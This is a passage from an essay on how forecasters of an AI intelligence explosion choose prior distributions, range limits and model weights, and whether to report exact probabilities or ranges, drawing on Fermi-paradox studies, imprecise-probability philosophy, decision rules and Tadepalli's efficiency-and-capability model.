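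Dependence can also reverse a conclusion. In *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, Verendel and Häggström (2015) discussed the puzzle that the universe contains a vast number of planets but no visible sign of other civilisations. They considered the probabilities of three steps: a planet develops life, that life produces a civilisation like ours, and that civilisation becomes visible across the universe. The absence of visible civilisations suggests that at least one of these probabilities is tiny. If astronomers found primitive life elsewhere, the first probability would probably not be the tiny one, so our chances of completing the last step would look worse.

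The calculation confirms this when the three probabilities are independent, on both a uniform and a logarithmic scale. When Verendel and Häggström instead assumed that all three are equal, discovering life improved the outlook. The reasoning is that a universe may favour complexity at every level or at none, so success at one step is a good sign for the others. They regard perfect equality as too extreme, but it shows that the direction of the result depends on an assumption for which there are no data.

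Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently. Like drawing r and λ separately, this keeps every run consistent with past growth, but it doesn't show that r and p are unrelated. Davidson and Houlden expect uncertainty about the parameter values to matter far more than the sampling method.

### Where does the range stop?

The limits of 0.4 and 3.6 come from a round factor of three. A factor of two would have given 0.6 to 2.4, and a factor of five 0.24 to 6. On the logarithmic scale, the chance that r exceeds 1 hardly changes, at 63%, 58% and 56% for factors of two, three and five. But the chance that r exceeds 3, which would mean much stronger acceleration, is zero with a factor of two, 8% with three and 22% with five. Forecasts of extreme outcomes therefore depend on the choice of factor far more than forecasts of whether progress accelerates do.

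Readers on the forum LessWrong raised this problem when discussing *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. One asked why the estimated room for fundamental improvements on the brain's learning algorithm was 3-fold to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or three million-fold. Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulation assumed. Another reader pointed out that the upper limits for the individual improvements added up to 14 orders of magnitude, whereas the simulation used 10 for the total. When Davidson reran the simulation with 16, the chance that more than ten years of AI progress would fit into one year rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed.

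When a range covers many orders of magnitude, the cut-off can determine nearly the whole answer. Verendel and Häggström needed a lower limit for the probability that a planet develops life, because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero. They set it at 10^−100, "somewhat arbitrarily". With that limit, there is a 78% chance that life arises on fewer than one planet in 10^22, which is about as many potentially habitable planets as they assume the observable universe contains. The chance would be 56% with a limit of 10^−50 and 98% with a limit of 10^−1000. Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes an even spread over the logarithm of the logarithm, which gives less weight to each additional order of magnitude. It takes its limit from a physical bound on entropy, which is a better basis for a cut-off, but it also requires choosing a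 different scale.

### Weights on rival equations

Modellers who are unsure which equation is right can run several and average the results, weighting each equation by how much they trust it. When one equation permits an explosion and another rules it out, the averaged forecast mostly reflects those weights.

Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, to 1, which amounts to giving that equation all the weight. Whitfill and Wu's estimate based on frontier experiments puts σ near zero, which makes an explosion almost impossible. If the second equation adds nothing to the chance that progress accelerates, averaging the two equations gives the following chances.

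| Weight on the equation with σ = 1 | r uniform | Logarithm of r uniform | 1/r uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| 90% | 73% | 52% | 29% |

If everyone agreed that r was above 1, each row would repeat its weight, and better estimates of r would not change the forecast.

In principle, data can set the weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each equation's prior weight by the average probability that the equation gave to the observed data. If both equations fit about equally well, the weights stay near their starting values. The average also depends on the parameter ranges that the modeller chose for each equation. If only a small part of a parameter's range fits the data, doubling the width of a uniform prior over that range halves the average. A range widened out of caution can therefore lower the weight of the equation that contains it.

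Weights matter within a single equation too. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient, with annual growth rates of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. He gives half the weight to the highest, which comes from the falling price of running models, because it is closest to the quantity his model uses. The other three get a sixth each. The weighted average is 0.92, and dividing it by the growth of research labour puts the returns on efficiency at 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. With equal weights, the average would be 0.79 and the returns 0.92. Under his method of combining uncertainties, the share of draws that meet the efficiency requirement would then fall from 56% to about 42%. His reasons for the unequal weights are sensible, but somebody else could reasonably have chosen equal ones. Tadepalli writes that his 49% is the share of draws from distributions he chose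 to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

### Why not use the best guesses alone?

Using a single best guess for each parameter is no safer, because that is also a distribution, one that gives all other values a probability of zero. With r fixed at 1.2, for example, progress accelerates in every run, although Davidson and Houlden's own distribution puts r below 1 in 42% of cases.

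Using a single best guess for each input can produce an enormous error when a model multiplies many uncertain numbers. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with nine factors whose product is the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. With the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is around 4 in 10^44. But when the factors are drawn at random from their ranges, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

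The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a small number of very crowded galaxies account for much of it, and the median is only about nine. A few low factors can make the product tiny, and a calculation with nine best guesses excludes that possibility. In this example, a simulation with crude distributions is far closer to the truth than a calculation with only best guesses.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the actual question of whether we are alone. When they drew each factor at random from the estimates in the scientific literature, there was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Their own distributions gave 52% and 38%. Most of the difference comes from the rate at which life begins, for which they assumed a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The exact percentages depend on that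 choice, but both sets of inputs support the conclusion that an empty galaxy should not surprise us. That conclusion still holds if the typical rate at which life begins is raised by ten orders of magnitude. They also report that two possible links between the factors, the spread of life between planets and sterilising gamma-ray bursts, had only a modest effect.

Davidson made a similar case for simulation in the LessWrong discussion, after a reader objected that the statistics gave an impression of more rigour than the evidence supported. He replied that the predictions would be worse without the simulation, because people are bad at working out in their heads what a set of guesses implies. He also said that others can enter their own values. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the guesses more reliable.

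### When does a distribution report knowledge?

The most direct basis for a distribution is a record of comparable cases, and a small one exists for r. Davidson and Houlden list Epoch AI's estimates for five kinds of software, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a group of problem-solving programs. The other three, for linear programming, computer vision and a class of logic problems, lie between 1.1 and 1.6, so four of the five exceed 1. A modeller who regards automated AI research as another case of the same kind can base a distribution on the spread of these estimates. However, five rough estimates are weak evidence about extreme values, and AI did not do the research on a fixed stock of chips in any of these fields.

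Where no such record exists, modellers can ask experts and test how far to trust them. The statistician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this in the 1980s and 1990s. Experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the unknown quantity and for calibration questions from the same field whose answers the organisers know. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the median, nine between the median and the 95th, and one above the 95th. If five fall into each of these four ranges, ten are outside the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges that should have contained 90% of them, and the expert's calibration score on a statistical test is below 0.001. The method gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow, and can exclude the rest.

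Testing experts on calibration questions supports a distribution in a way that a round factor of three cannot, because the experts could have failed the test. The organisers still have to choose a scale, because they measure how narrow a range is against a uniform or logarithmic background. The test also helps only if skill on the calibration questions carries over to the real question. For a takeoff model, suitable calibration questions might concern next year's growth in software efficiency or the result of a forthcoming study of how much AI speeds up engineers. Good answers would be a reason to trust an expert's view of the next year or two of research, but they would be weaker evidence about research without people, which no expert has observed.

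Experts' estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey of five researchers about how much faster AI progress would become when AI takes over the research. The researchers' answers averaged 5-fold when they were asked directly, and 14-fold when they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up. Calibration questions could show which way of asking gives better answers. Without them, the modeller has to choose between 5 and 14.

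An elicited distribution reflects knowledge to the extent that different evidence could have changed it. Its percentiles should come from comparable cases or from people who have done well on comparable questions, and the result should stay about the same when the modeller switches to another scale or slightly moves the limits of the range. If the limits are round numbers, the shape is chosen by convention, and no observation has ever counted against the limits or the shape, the distribution only restates a guess.

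By this standard, the four inputs of the Forethought simulation differ widely. The distribution for r starts from measured growth in computer vision, and the one for the initial speed-up draws on several surveys and calculations that can at least be compared. Davidson and Houlden write that they know of no good evidence about one of the two components of p, and they call their estimate of how far software can improve especially speculative. The simulation combines all four inputs into a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year. Davidson and Houlden advise readers to take at most one significant figure of such results seriously.

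## Should a forecaster state one probability or a range of them?

The chance that r exceeds 1 is 81% if probability is spread evenly over r, 58% if it is spread evenly over the logarithm of r, and 33% if it is spread evenly over 1/r. A forecaster who sees no good reason to prefer one of these scales can pick one anyway and publish its number, or keep all three distributions and report that the chance lies between 33% and 81%. Philosophers call the second option an imprecise probability, a belief represented by a set of distributions instead of a single one. An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

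An imprecise probability is different from a wide distribution. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AI research will be fully automated between 2027 and 2060 is very uncertain about the date but may still have an exact median, such as 2034. A forecaster with imprecise probabilities would have a range of medians rather than a single one.

### The exchange about AI 2027

Readers of AI 2027 argued about this on the forum LessWrong. Peter Johnson, one of the critics whose corrections later changed the model, complained that many of its inputs were intuitions that nobody else could reproduce. Eli Lifland asked him which step of this argument he rejected:

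1. It is important to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work, will arrive.
2. A forecast that takes all the significant factors into account needs intuitive estimates of several important parameters.
3. It is still worth trying and publishing the results, because this improves public understanding and shows the forecasters' reasoning more clearly than a vague justification without a model.
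4. Publishing models like AI 2027's is therefore good and important.

Johnson replied that he had nothing against publishing such models, but that the most influential assumptions belonged at the front. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about rational belief under deep uncertainty, objected to the third step, though his objection depended on what Lifland meant by "trying". Lifland had pointed out that intelligence analysts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, also rely on intuition. DiGiovanni answered that AGI forecasters predict unprecedented events and get little feedback on their guesses, and that informed people keep disagreeing. He therefore doubted that the success of intuition in other fields shows it can set the parameters of an AI forecast precisely.

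DiGiovanni argued that if our beliefs in this field should be imprecise, the more transparent report is a forecast that is imprecise but still quantitative. Suppose a modeller is choosing a median for some parameter and hesitates between 40 and 50, with no reason to favour either. DiGiovanni would keep both values and everything between them. He would still reject a median of 2060 for the arrival of AGI, because he thinks the pace of progress counts against it.

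Lifland agreed that nobody can determine the parameters precisely, but said the case for his work did not depend on doing so. He valued such models for introducing new frameworks and for communicating the reasons behind a forecast. DiGiovanni then asked whether Lifland's actual beliefs were ranges and he published exact distributions only as illustrations. DiGiovanni thought this practice could mislead readers.

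Lifland also said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly meant to explain the team's reasoning, and that changing the dates in the finished scenario would have taken a lot of work. A forecast meant to explain reasoning should also show where the reasoning does not settle the number. A reader given only a median of 40 cannot tell whether the forecaster had grounds for preferring it to 50.

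Lifland's four steps justify publishing the equations, the inputs and the program. The critic titotal could find the error in AI 2027's research speedup because all of these were public. None of the steps requires a single distribution for each input, since anyone can run the same program with several distributions. So a forecaster can accept Lifland's conclusion and still report the results as a range.

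Another commenter objected that DiGiovanni's argument would prevent anyone from stating a median for an unprecedented event, even though forecasters had done reasonably well on increasingly unprecedented ones. DiGiovanni replied that a forecast should become gradually less precise as its subject becomes less familiar, but admitted that he had no exact rule for how wide the range should be.

### Reasons for believing a range

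The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of distributions to a committee. Each member holds one distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. The person whose beliefs the set represents accepts only what all the members agree on, for example that the chance of r exceeding 1 is at least 33%.

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley defended using sets of probabilities. Levi argued that an exact probability can be unwarranted and arbitrary even for someone who has thought the matter through. Walley thought imprecision should reflect a lack of information. Joyce distinguished the balance of the evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is).

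*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, gives the example of an object with sides marked A and B whose physical behaviour is uncertain. Someone who has never seen it thrown might give a 50% chance that it lands on A. Someone who has watched a thousand throws, half of which landed on A, would give the same probability but has far more evidence for it. Ranges can show this difference, since the newcomer can report 0 to 100% and the observer a narrow range around 50%.

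A defender of exact probabilities can also express the difference by how much each person would revise the estimate. After a few throws, the newcomer would change it a great deal, while the observer would hardly change it at all. But this difference does not show up in the probability for the next throw, which is the number a reader usually sees.

Sets of distributions also help with the choice between spreading probability evenly over r and spreading it evenly over 1/r. The *Imprecise Probabilities* article describes Chandler's argument that someone who suspends judgment about a quantity should treat intervals of equal length alike, and should also suspend judgment about its inverse. The set of all distributions meets both requirements, but no single distribution does, because an even spread over r is uneven over 1/r.

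Some ranges follow from exact probabilities by arithmetic. For example, if the link between Tadepalli's two requirements for an explosion is unknown, the share of draws that meet both could be anywhere from 41% to 56%. No one has to choose these limits, so the range is easier to defend than one that depends on which distributions the forecaster found plausible.

### Elga's bets

*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. Elga imagines offering someone who cares only about money two bets on the same claim, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

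Let p be the probability that r exceeds 1. Bet A is then worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, and Bet B is worth 25p − 10. As p rises from 33% to 81%, the value of A falls from $6.75 to −$5.25, and the value of B rises from −$1.75 to $10.25. Someone who states this range and judges each bet separately could reasonably refuse both, and so miss the certain $5 from taking both. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%.

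Elga considers several repairs. The person could judge every bet by the midpoint of the range, here 57%, but that restores the exactness the range was supposed to avoid. Refusing A could narrow the range to 60% to 81%, which would make B attractive, but refusing a bet is not evidence about r. The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that once A is gone, accepting B has the same consequences as it would for someone never offered A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

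Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. Others hold that people should sometimes stick to a plan even when breaking it would leave them no worse off. If the person compares complete plans before the first offer, taking both bets beats refusing both by $5 at every probability in the range, which rules out refusing both. Elga and his opponents disagree about whether it can be irrational to abandon such a plan later.

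Elga's argument is a weaker objection to publishing a range than to holding one as a private belief. His view allows two perfectly rational people to have different exact probabilities on the same evidence. A forecaster who agrees with him could still publish the range of probabilities that the evidence permits, and each reader could adopt one of them.

### Learning, averaging and the edges of the range

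The philosopher Roger White raised another objection, known as dilation. Suppose someone who knows the true value of r covers both sides of a fair coin with labels. If r exceeds 1, heads is labelled "yes" and tails "no". Otherwise, the labels are swapped. You toss the coin and see "yes".

Before the toss, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if and only if r exceeds 1, so the chance of heads is between 33% and 81%. If you had seen "no", it would be between 19% and 67%. You knew before looking that either result would turn an exact probability into a range, which seems a strange effect for evidence to have.

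The result is less strange if we look at the individual distributions. A forecaster with an exact 81% for r exceeding 1 would also have moved from 50% to 81% for heads, because the two claims are now either both true or both false. Defenders of imprecision can say that the coin has become as uncertain as r. But there is still the drawback that before looking, you would have accepted any bet on heads at better than even odds, and after looking, you may have no view about many of those bets.

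A very large set of priors can also make learning impossible. In the example of the unfamiliar object, people often represent a prior as a number of imaginary earlier throws. If the set allows any number of them, one prior might start with a million imaginary throws that landed on B. After 100 real throws that all land on A, updating this prior still gives A a chance of only 0.01%. The upper limit stays near 100%, so the range has hardly changed.

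Walley's remedy was to limit the number of imaginary throws. If each prior counts as two imaginary throws, divided between A and B in any proportion, ten real throws that all land on A narrow the range from 0–100% to 83–100%. With 20 imaginary throws, it is still 33–100%. The range now narrows with evidence, but how quickly depends on the number of imaginary throws, which the forecaster has to choose.

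In a takeoff model, new data can narrow the range for r, so the set of priors should leave out any that respond too little to data. A range for λ that stays wide during steady growth is not a defect, because once r is known, data from steady growth would not further change a single distribution for λ either.

The edges of the range are also arbitrary. If the modeller adds an even spread over r² and one over 1/r² to the other three, the range for the probability that r exceeds 1 widens from 33–81% to 15–93%. Higher powers would push it closer to 0–100%. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) concedes that the exact limits are arbitrary but argues that a range still requires less arbitrariness than a single number. He treats our degrees of belief as vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. This is a good answer unless moving the edges a little would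 change the reader's decision.

Averaging the set into one probability requires weights, and in *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that the forecaster often has no better grounds for the weights than for the distributions. Equal weights don't solve this, because the average then depends on which distributions are on the list. The average is 57% for the three original distributions. Including the two added spreads would lower it slightly to 56%, but including only the one over 1/r² would lower it to 47%.

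Averaging can also make two events dependent when every distribution in the set treats them as independent. The *Imprecise Probabilities* article gives the example of two people who both consider events X and Y independent. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions gives each event a probability of 1/2 and both together 5/18, or about 28%, instead of the 25% that independence would imply. Someone who trusts both people equally can defend this dependence, since the occurrence of X is some evidence for the second person's view, which makes Y more likely. But the averaged distribution loses the independence of X and Y, which was the one thing the two people agreed on.

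### The practical case for one number

A single probability is easier to test than a range. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If r turns out to exceed 1, a forecast of 58% scores 0.18 and one of 33% scores 0.45. A forecast of 33% to 81% could score anywhere from 0.04 to 0.45, depending on which probability in the range is used, and a forecast of 0 to 100% could never be wrong.

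Single numbers are also easier to compare and correct than ranges. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding earlier, readers could see the size and direction of the change and ask for his reasons. A forecaster who gives a range of medians can move either end without anyone knowing what has changed.

One outcome is not enough to identify the better forecaster. If r exceeds 1, someone who said 81% will have given that outcome only about 2.5 times the probability that someone who said 33% did. Scores are much more informative for questions that come up often, such as how long next year's time horizons will be. AI forecasters therefore have good reason to state exact probabilities for such questions, even if they give a range for the takeoff itself.

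*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving the exact estimate with a measure of how much it might change. A forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 should report 0.37, because rounding it to "roughly 0.4" loses information. The forecaster can add that an hour's thought might move the estimate up or down by a factor of two.

This advice is useful but needs care when a parameter is open. An opinion about λ, for example, would look resilient during steady growth even though no data support it. The forecaster should therefore say which evidence could change the number and whether anyone is likely to obtain it.

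Past forecasts give some support for stating exact probabilities. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, notes that precise geopolitical forecasts do better than chance even on murky questions. DiGiovanni answers that an imprecise forecast is not a random guess, so beating chance does not show that exact numbers are better than ranges. Past forecasts also do not show how many digits of a probability are informative, or how far forecasters' skill carries over to an unfamiliar field.

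Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, challenges the usual arguments for precision by applying them to extra digits. He imagines a friend who states probabilities to eight digits and claims that people who use more decimals do better, or that rounding loses information. Someone who rejects the extra digits needs a reason why the same arguments should succeed at two digits. A believer in exact probabilities can answer that people round because their time and brainpower are limited, and that an ideal forecaster would still have all eight digits.

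*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats a forecaster who can't think of every possibility as someone with too little computing power, and assumes that such a person can't predict which way further reflection will move an estimate. If so, today's estimate is reasonable to act on. But the argument starts from a single estimate, so it offers little help to someone who is torn between 33% and 81% and sees no reason to start from any one number in between.

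### What does a decision need?

Suppose a company would lose $100 million if AI progress accelerated after full automation, and a precaution would prevent the whole loss. If the precaution costs c, the loss is L and the probability of acceleration is p, then the expected loss without the precaution is p·L. Buying it is worthwhile if

p · L > c, or equivalently p > c/L

If the precaution costs $10 million, c/L is 0.1 and the company should buy it whether the probability is 33% or 81%. If it costs $90 million, the company should not buy it at either probability. Agreeing on one probability within the range would not change either decision. But at $50 million, c/L is 0.5, and the company should buy under the even spreads over r and its logarithm but not under the one over 1/r. A forecaster who published only the 58% would have made that choice for the company without telling it that the choice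 depended on the scale.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases. The table applies three of them to the range of 33% to 81%, with a single probability for comparison.

| Rule | Buy the precaution if it costs less than | Decision at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 58% | $58 million | Buy |
| Maximality | $33 million | Either choice is allowed |
| Maximin expected utility | $81 million | Buy |
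| Minimax regret | $57 million | Buy |

Under maximality, which DiGiovanni takes as his starting point, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The rule forbids buying above $81 million and allows either choice between $33 million and $81 million. Its known fault is that it permits too much, and *A note against the maximality rule* criticizes it for this. A company with an exact probability of 50% would be indifferent at $50 million and would buy if offered a $1 million discount. Under maximality, a discount does not require the company to buy until the price falls below $33 million. DiGiovanni suggests choosing between the permitted options on other grounds, such as moral duties. He adds that the rule still gives clear answers to everyday questions, because no plausible distribution makes it safer to walk blindly into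 the road than to use the pavement.

Maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, selects the option with the highest worst-case expected utility. The expected loss without the precaution could be as high as $81 million, so under this rule the company will pay any amount less than that for the precaution.

Maximin can explain a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. No single probability distribution fits both choices, but maximin does because it ranks bets by their worst-case chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red and zero for blue, and 2/3 for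 "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue".

Maximin's fault is that it ignores everything except the worst case. The company would make the same decision if the lower limit were zero or 80% instead of 33%. If an adviser adds the even spread over r² to the set, the company will pay up to $93 million instead of $81 million, although nobody has learned anything about AI. A person using maximin would also refuse both of Elga's bets if they judged them one at a time.

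Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same distribution. At a price of $50 million, buying costs at most $17 million more than not buying, a gap reached when the true chance is 33%. Not buying costs at most $31 million more than buying, reached when the true chance is 81%. The company buys because $17 million is the smaller maximum. In this simple case the rule gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, so it also depends on the range's endpoints.

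Its better-known fault is that adding an option can change the choice between the others, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the company could also expand its business, which would earn $50 million if progress did not accelerate and lose $140 million if it did. At 33%, expanding would have the lowest expected loss, about $13 million. The greatest regret is now $37 million for buying, $31 million for not buying and $54 million for expanding. Not buying has the smallest of these, so the company no longer buys the precaution, and it doesn't expand either.

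Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation helped develop, is more a search method than a formula. Analysts test plans under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, and then try to improve it. In this example, they would find that the plan of not buying the precaution fails when r exceeds 1. They might then suggest paying a small fee to keep the precaution available and buying it if early measurements point to acceleration.

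But the analysts still have to decide what counts as an acceptable result and which cases to test. If they rank plans by the share of cases in which each succeeds, the result again depends on how they space the tested values. Not buying succeeds in 19% of cases if the values are spaced evenly in r, 42% if evenly in log r, and 67% if evenly in 1/r. The method is safest when the analysts report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of counting cases.

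All of these rules require judgment, but the company needs a rule only if its c/L falls inside the range. A forecaster usually doesn't know c/L, which differs from reader to reader, but publishing the range lets readers see whether the disagreement affects their decisions. Readers it does affect may still want the forecaster's best guess, and a forecaster can give both.

### Planning with broad timelines

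In another essay from 2026, Toby Ord recommended "broad timelines", meaning a distribution spread over decades, instead of committing to an early or a late date. He argued that informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range, and that many of them are very uncertain themselves. For example, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

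Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years ahead. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His distribution is broad, but it is a single distribution, and he used exact probabilities from it in his planning. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have an effect and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so a book project would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

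One commenter agreed that timelines should be broad but put a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years. That is a different milestone, but suppose that either event would make the book worthless. The book's expected value is then between 50% and 80% of what it would otherwise be. If the book would otherwise be worth more than twice as much as a project with immediate benefits, it is the better choice at both ends of the range. If it would be worth less than 1.25 times as much, it is the worse choice at both ends. The disagreement about probabilities affects the choice only between these two figures, and Ord noted that the best option is often several times better than the second best.

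The same commenter argued that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, partly because early AI would be riskier and the world would have changed less by then. Ord accepted that work on AI safety may be more valuable now, while few people do it. They disagree about how much the work would achieve if AI came early, so they would still disagree even if everyone used the same distribution.

Other readers asked what exactly Ord was forecasting. One pointed out that AI could reach three milestones at quite different times: becoming able to take over, making half of all people permanently unemployable, and doubling the pace of technological progress. Each would need its own distribution. Ord replied that a crisp definition might be less useful, because he wanted to know when people need to be prepared by. That is a fair reason for a planner, but nobody can score a forecast if people disagree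 about whether the event has happened, so a vague milestone loses one of the main advantages of an exact probability.

Another reader wondered how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in statistics. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That summary fits Kokotajlo's distribution and Ord's own, but not the view of Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

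## What can a modeller report in place of one distribution?

Readers can see from a range such as 33% to 81% how far a forecast moves, but not which assumptions move it. A modeller can show directly how the forecast depends on the assumptions, using a map of the parameter values that lead to an explosion, a table of conditional forecasts, bounds that tighten with each added assumption, or a sensitivity analysis. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper is a good test case for all four, because he published a simulation result of 49% and warned readers not to treat it as a probability.

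### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed, and people do the tasks that AI can't.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the rest. Research output then has a ceiling,

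L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. Even if it did them instantly and for free, research output could be at most 10 times that of the people alone if σ is 0, and about 370 times if σ is 0.61. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same chips over all of them. The AI workforce doesn't grow, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

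An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k · s · g_h / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_ν, g_R and g_h are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research labour and AI's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes steady past growth, so he needs only these ratios and not λ or β. The factor s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than larger training runs.

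The parameter k sets how much work AI automates as its horizon lengthens. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He also assumes that, beyond a certain length, each doubling of length cuts the hours of work in longer tasks by the same fraction (a Pareto distribution). At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the work that only people could do before.

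| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (g_ν) | 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year | 0.42 to 2.02 | Weighted average of four estimates |
| Research labour growth (g_R) | 0.86, or 2.4-fold a year | 0.64 to 1.15 | Staff at leading AI companies |
| Time horizon growth (g_h) | 1.93, or doubling every 131 days | 1.57 to 2.36 | METR's trend since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Comparison of algorithmic progress with training compute |
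| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Times that people took on METR's tasks |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Value used in Epoch AI's GATE model |

At the central values, the efficiency return is 1.07 and the capability return is 3.45, so both conditions hold. But both hold in only 49% of 200,000 random draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37% of draws, only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in the remaining 7%.

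The efficiency return is so close to 1 that a small change in either of its inputs can push it below 1. The capability return is also lower in the simulation, where its median is 2.01, than at the central values, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

All of these results assume that there are always enough chips for experiments. Tadepalli counts only the computing used to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The model also leaves out full automation of research and AI that chooses research directions better than any person.

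### A map of the outcomes

A region map groups the possible parameter values by the outcome they lead to, so the modeller doesn't need to say how likely any value is. The map is simple for the efficiency condition, which requires efficiency to grow faster than research labour. The capability condition depends on more inputs, two of which are especially uncertain.

One is k, which Tadepalli estimates from METR tasks that took people longer than four hours. Only 15 of the 96 tasks with measured times are that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours. A cut-off of one or two hours adds tasks but gives a much lower k. The other is σ, for which Tadepalli says no estimate exists. The table gives the capability return for several values of each, with the other inputs at their central values.

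| Cut-off for long tasks | k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (27 tasks) | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 hours (19 tasks) | 0.73 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 4 hours (15 tasks) | 1.31 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

With the four-hour cut-off, the condition holds at every σ in the range. With a one-hour cut-off, it holds only if σ is above 0.46. Readers who have a view about σ can find the matching column and see whether the choice of cut-off changes the result.

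The condition holds in six of the nine cells, but that fraction is not a probability, because an extra column at σ = 0.1 would change the count without adding any evidence. The area of a region on a map depends on the scale of its axes in the same way, so it is not a probability either, and neither is an even spread over r.

Some conclusions hold everywhere on the map. If the efficiency return is at most 1, there is no explosion in this model, however fast capability improves. Tadepalli infers that a government wanting to prevent an explosion could limit efficiency growth. This would require cutting the efficiency return by about 6% at the central values, but by 60% if the return is 2.52, the top of its 95% interval. The advice to limit efficiency growth follows from the equations alone, but the size of the necessary cut depends on a very uncertain estimate.

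A modeller can also report a boundary when one input is too poorly known to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the effect of AI capability on research. They set the return to research at 1 and the response of capability to software efficiency at about 6.5, a value from Epoch AI's work on how capability rises with training compute. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires the effect of capability on research to exceed 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of 15%. Similarly, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines the start of self-amplifying progress by a stability boundary rather than a particular level of intelligence. New measurements of the unknown input don't change the boundary, as long as the equations and the other inputs remain valid.

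### Conditional forecasts

Region maps become hard to read when more than two inputs matter. A conditional forecast fixes one or two disputed assumptions and gives the result for each choice. Epoch AI's website offers several forms of this for Davidson's model. Visitors can enter their own parameters, compare scenarios side by side, or see the Monte Carlo results under a more aggressive distribution for the computing needed to automate all tasks.

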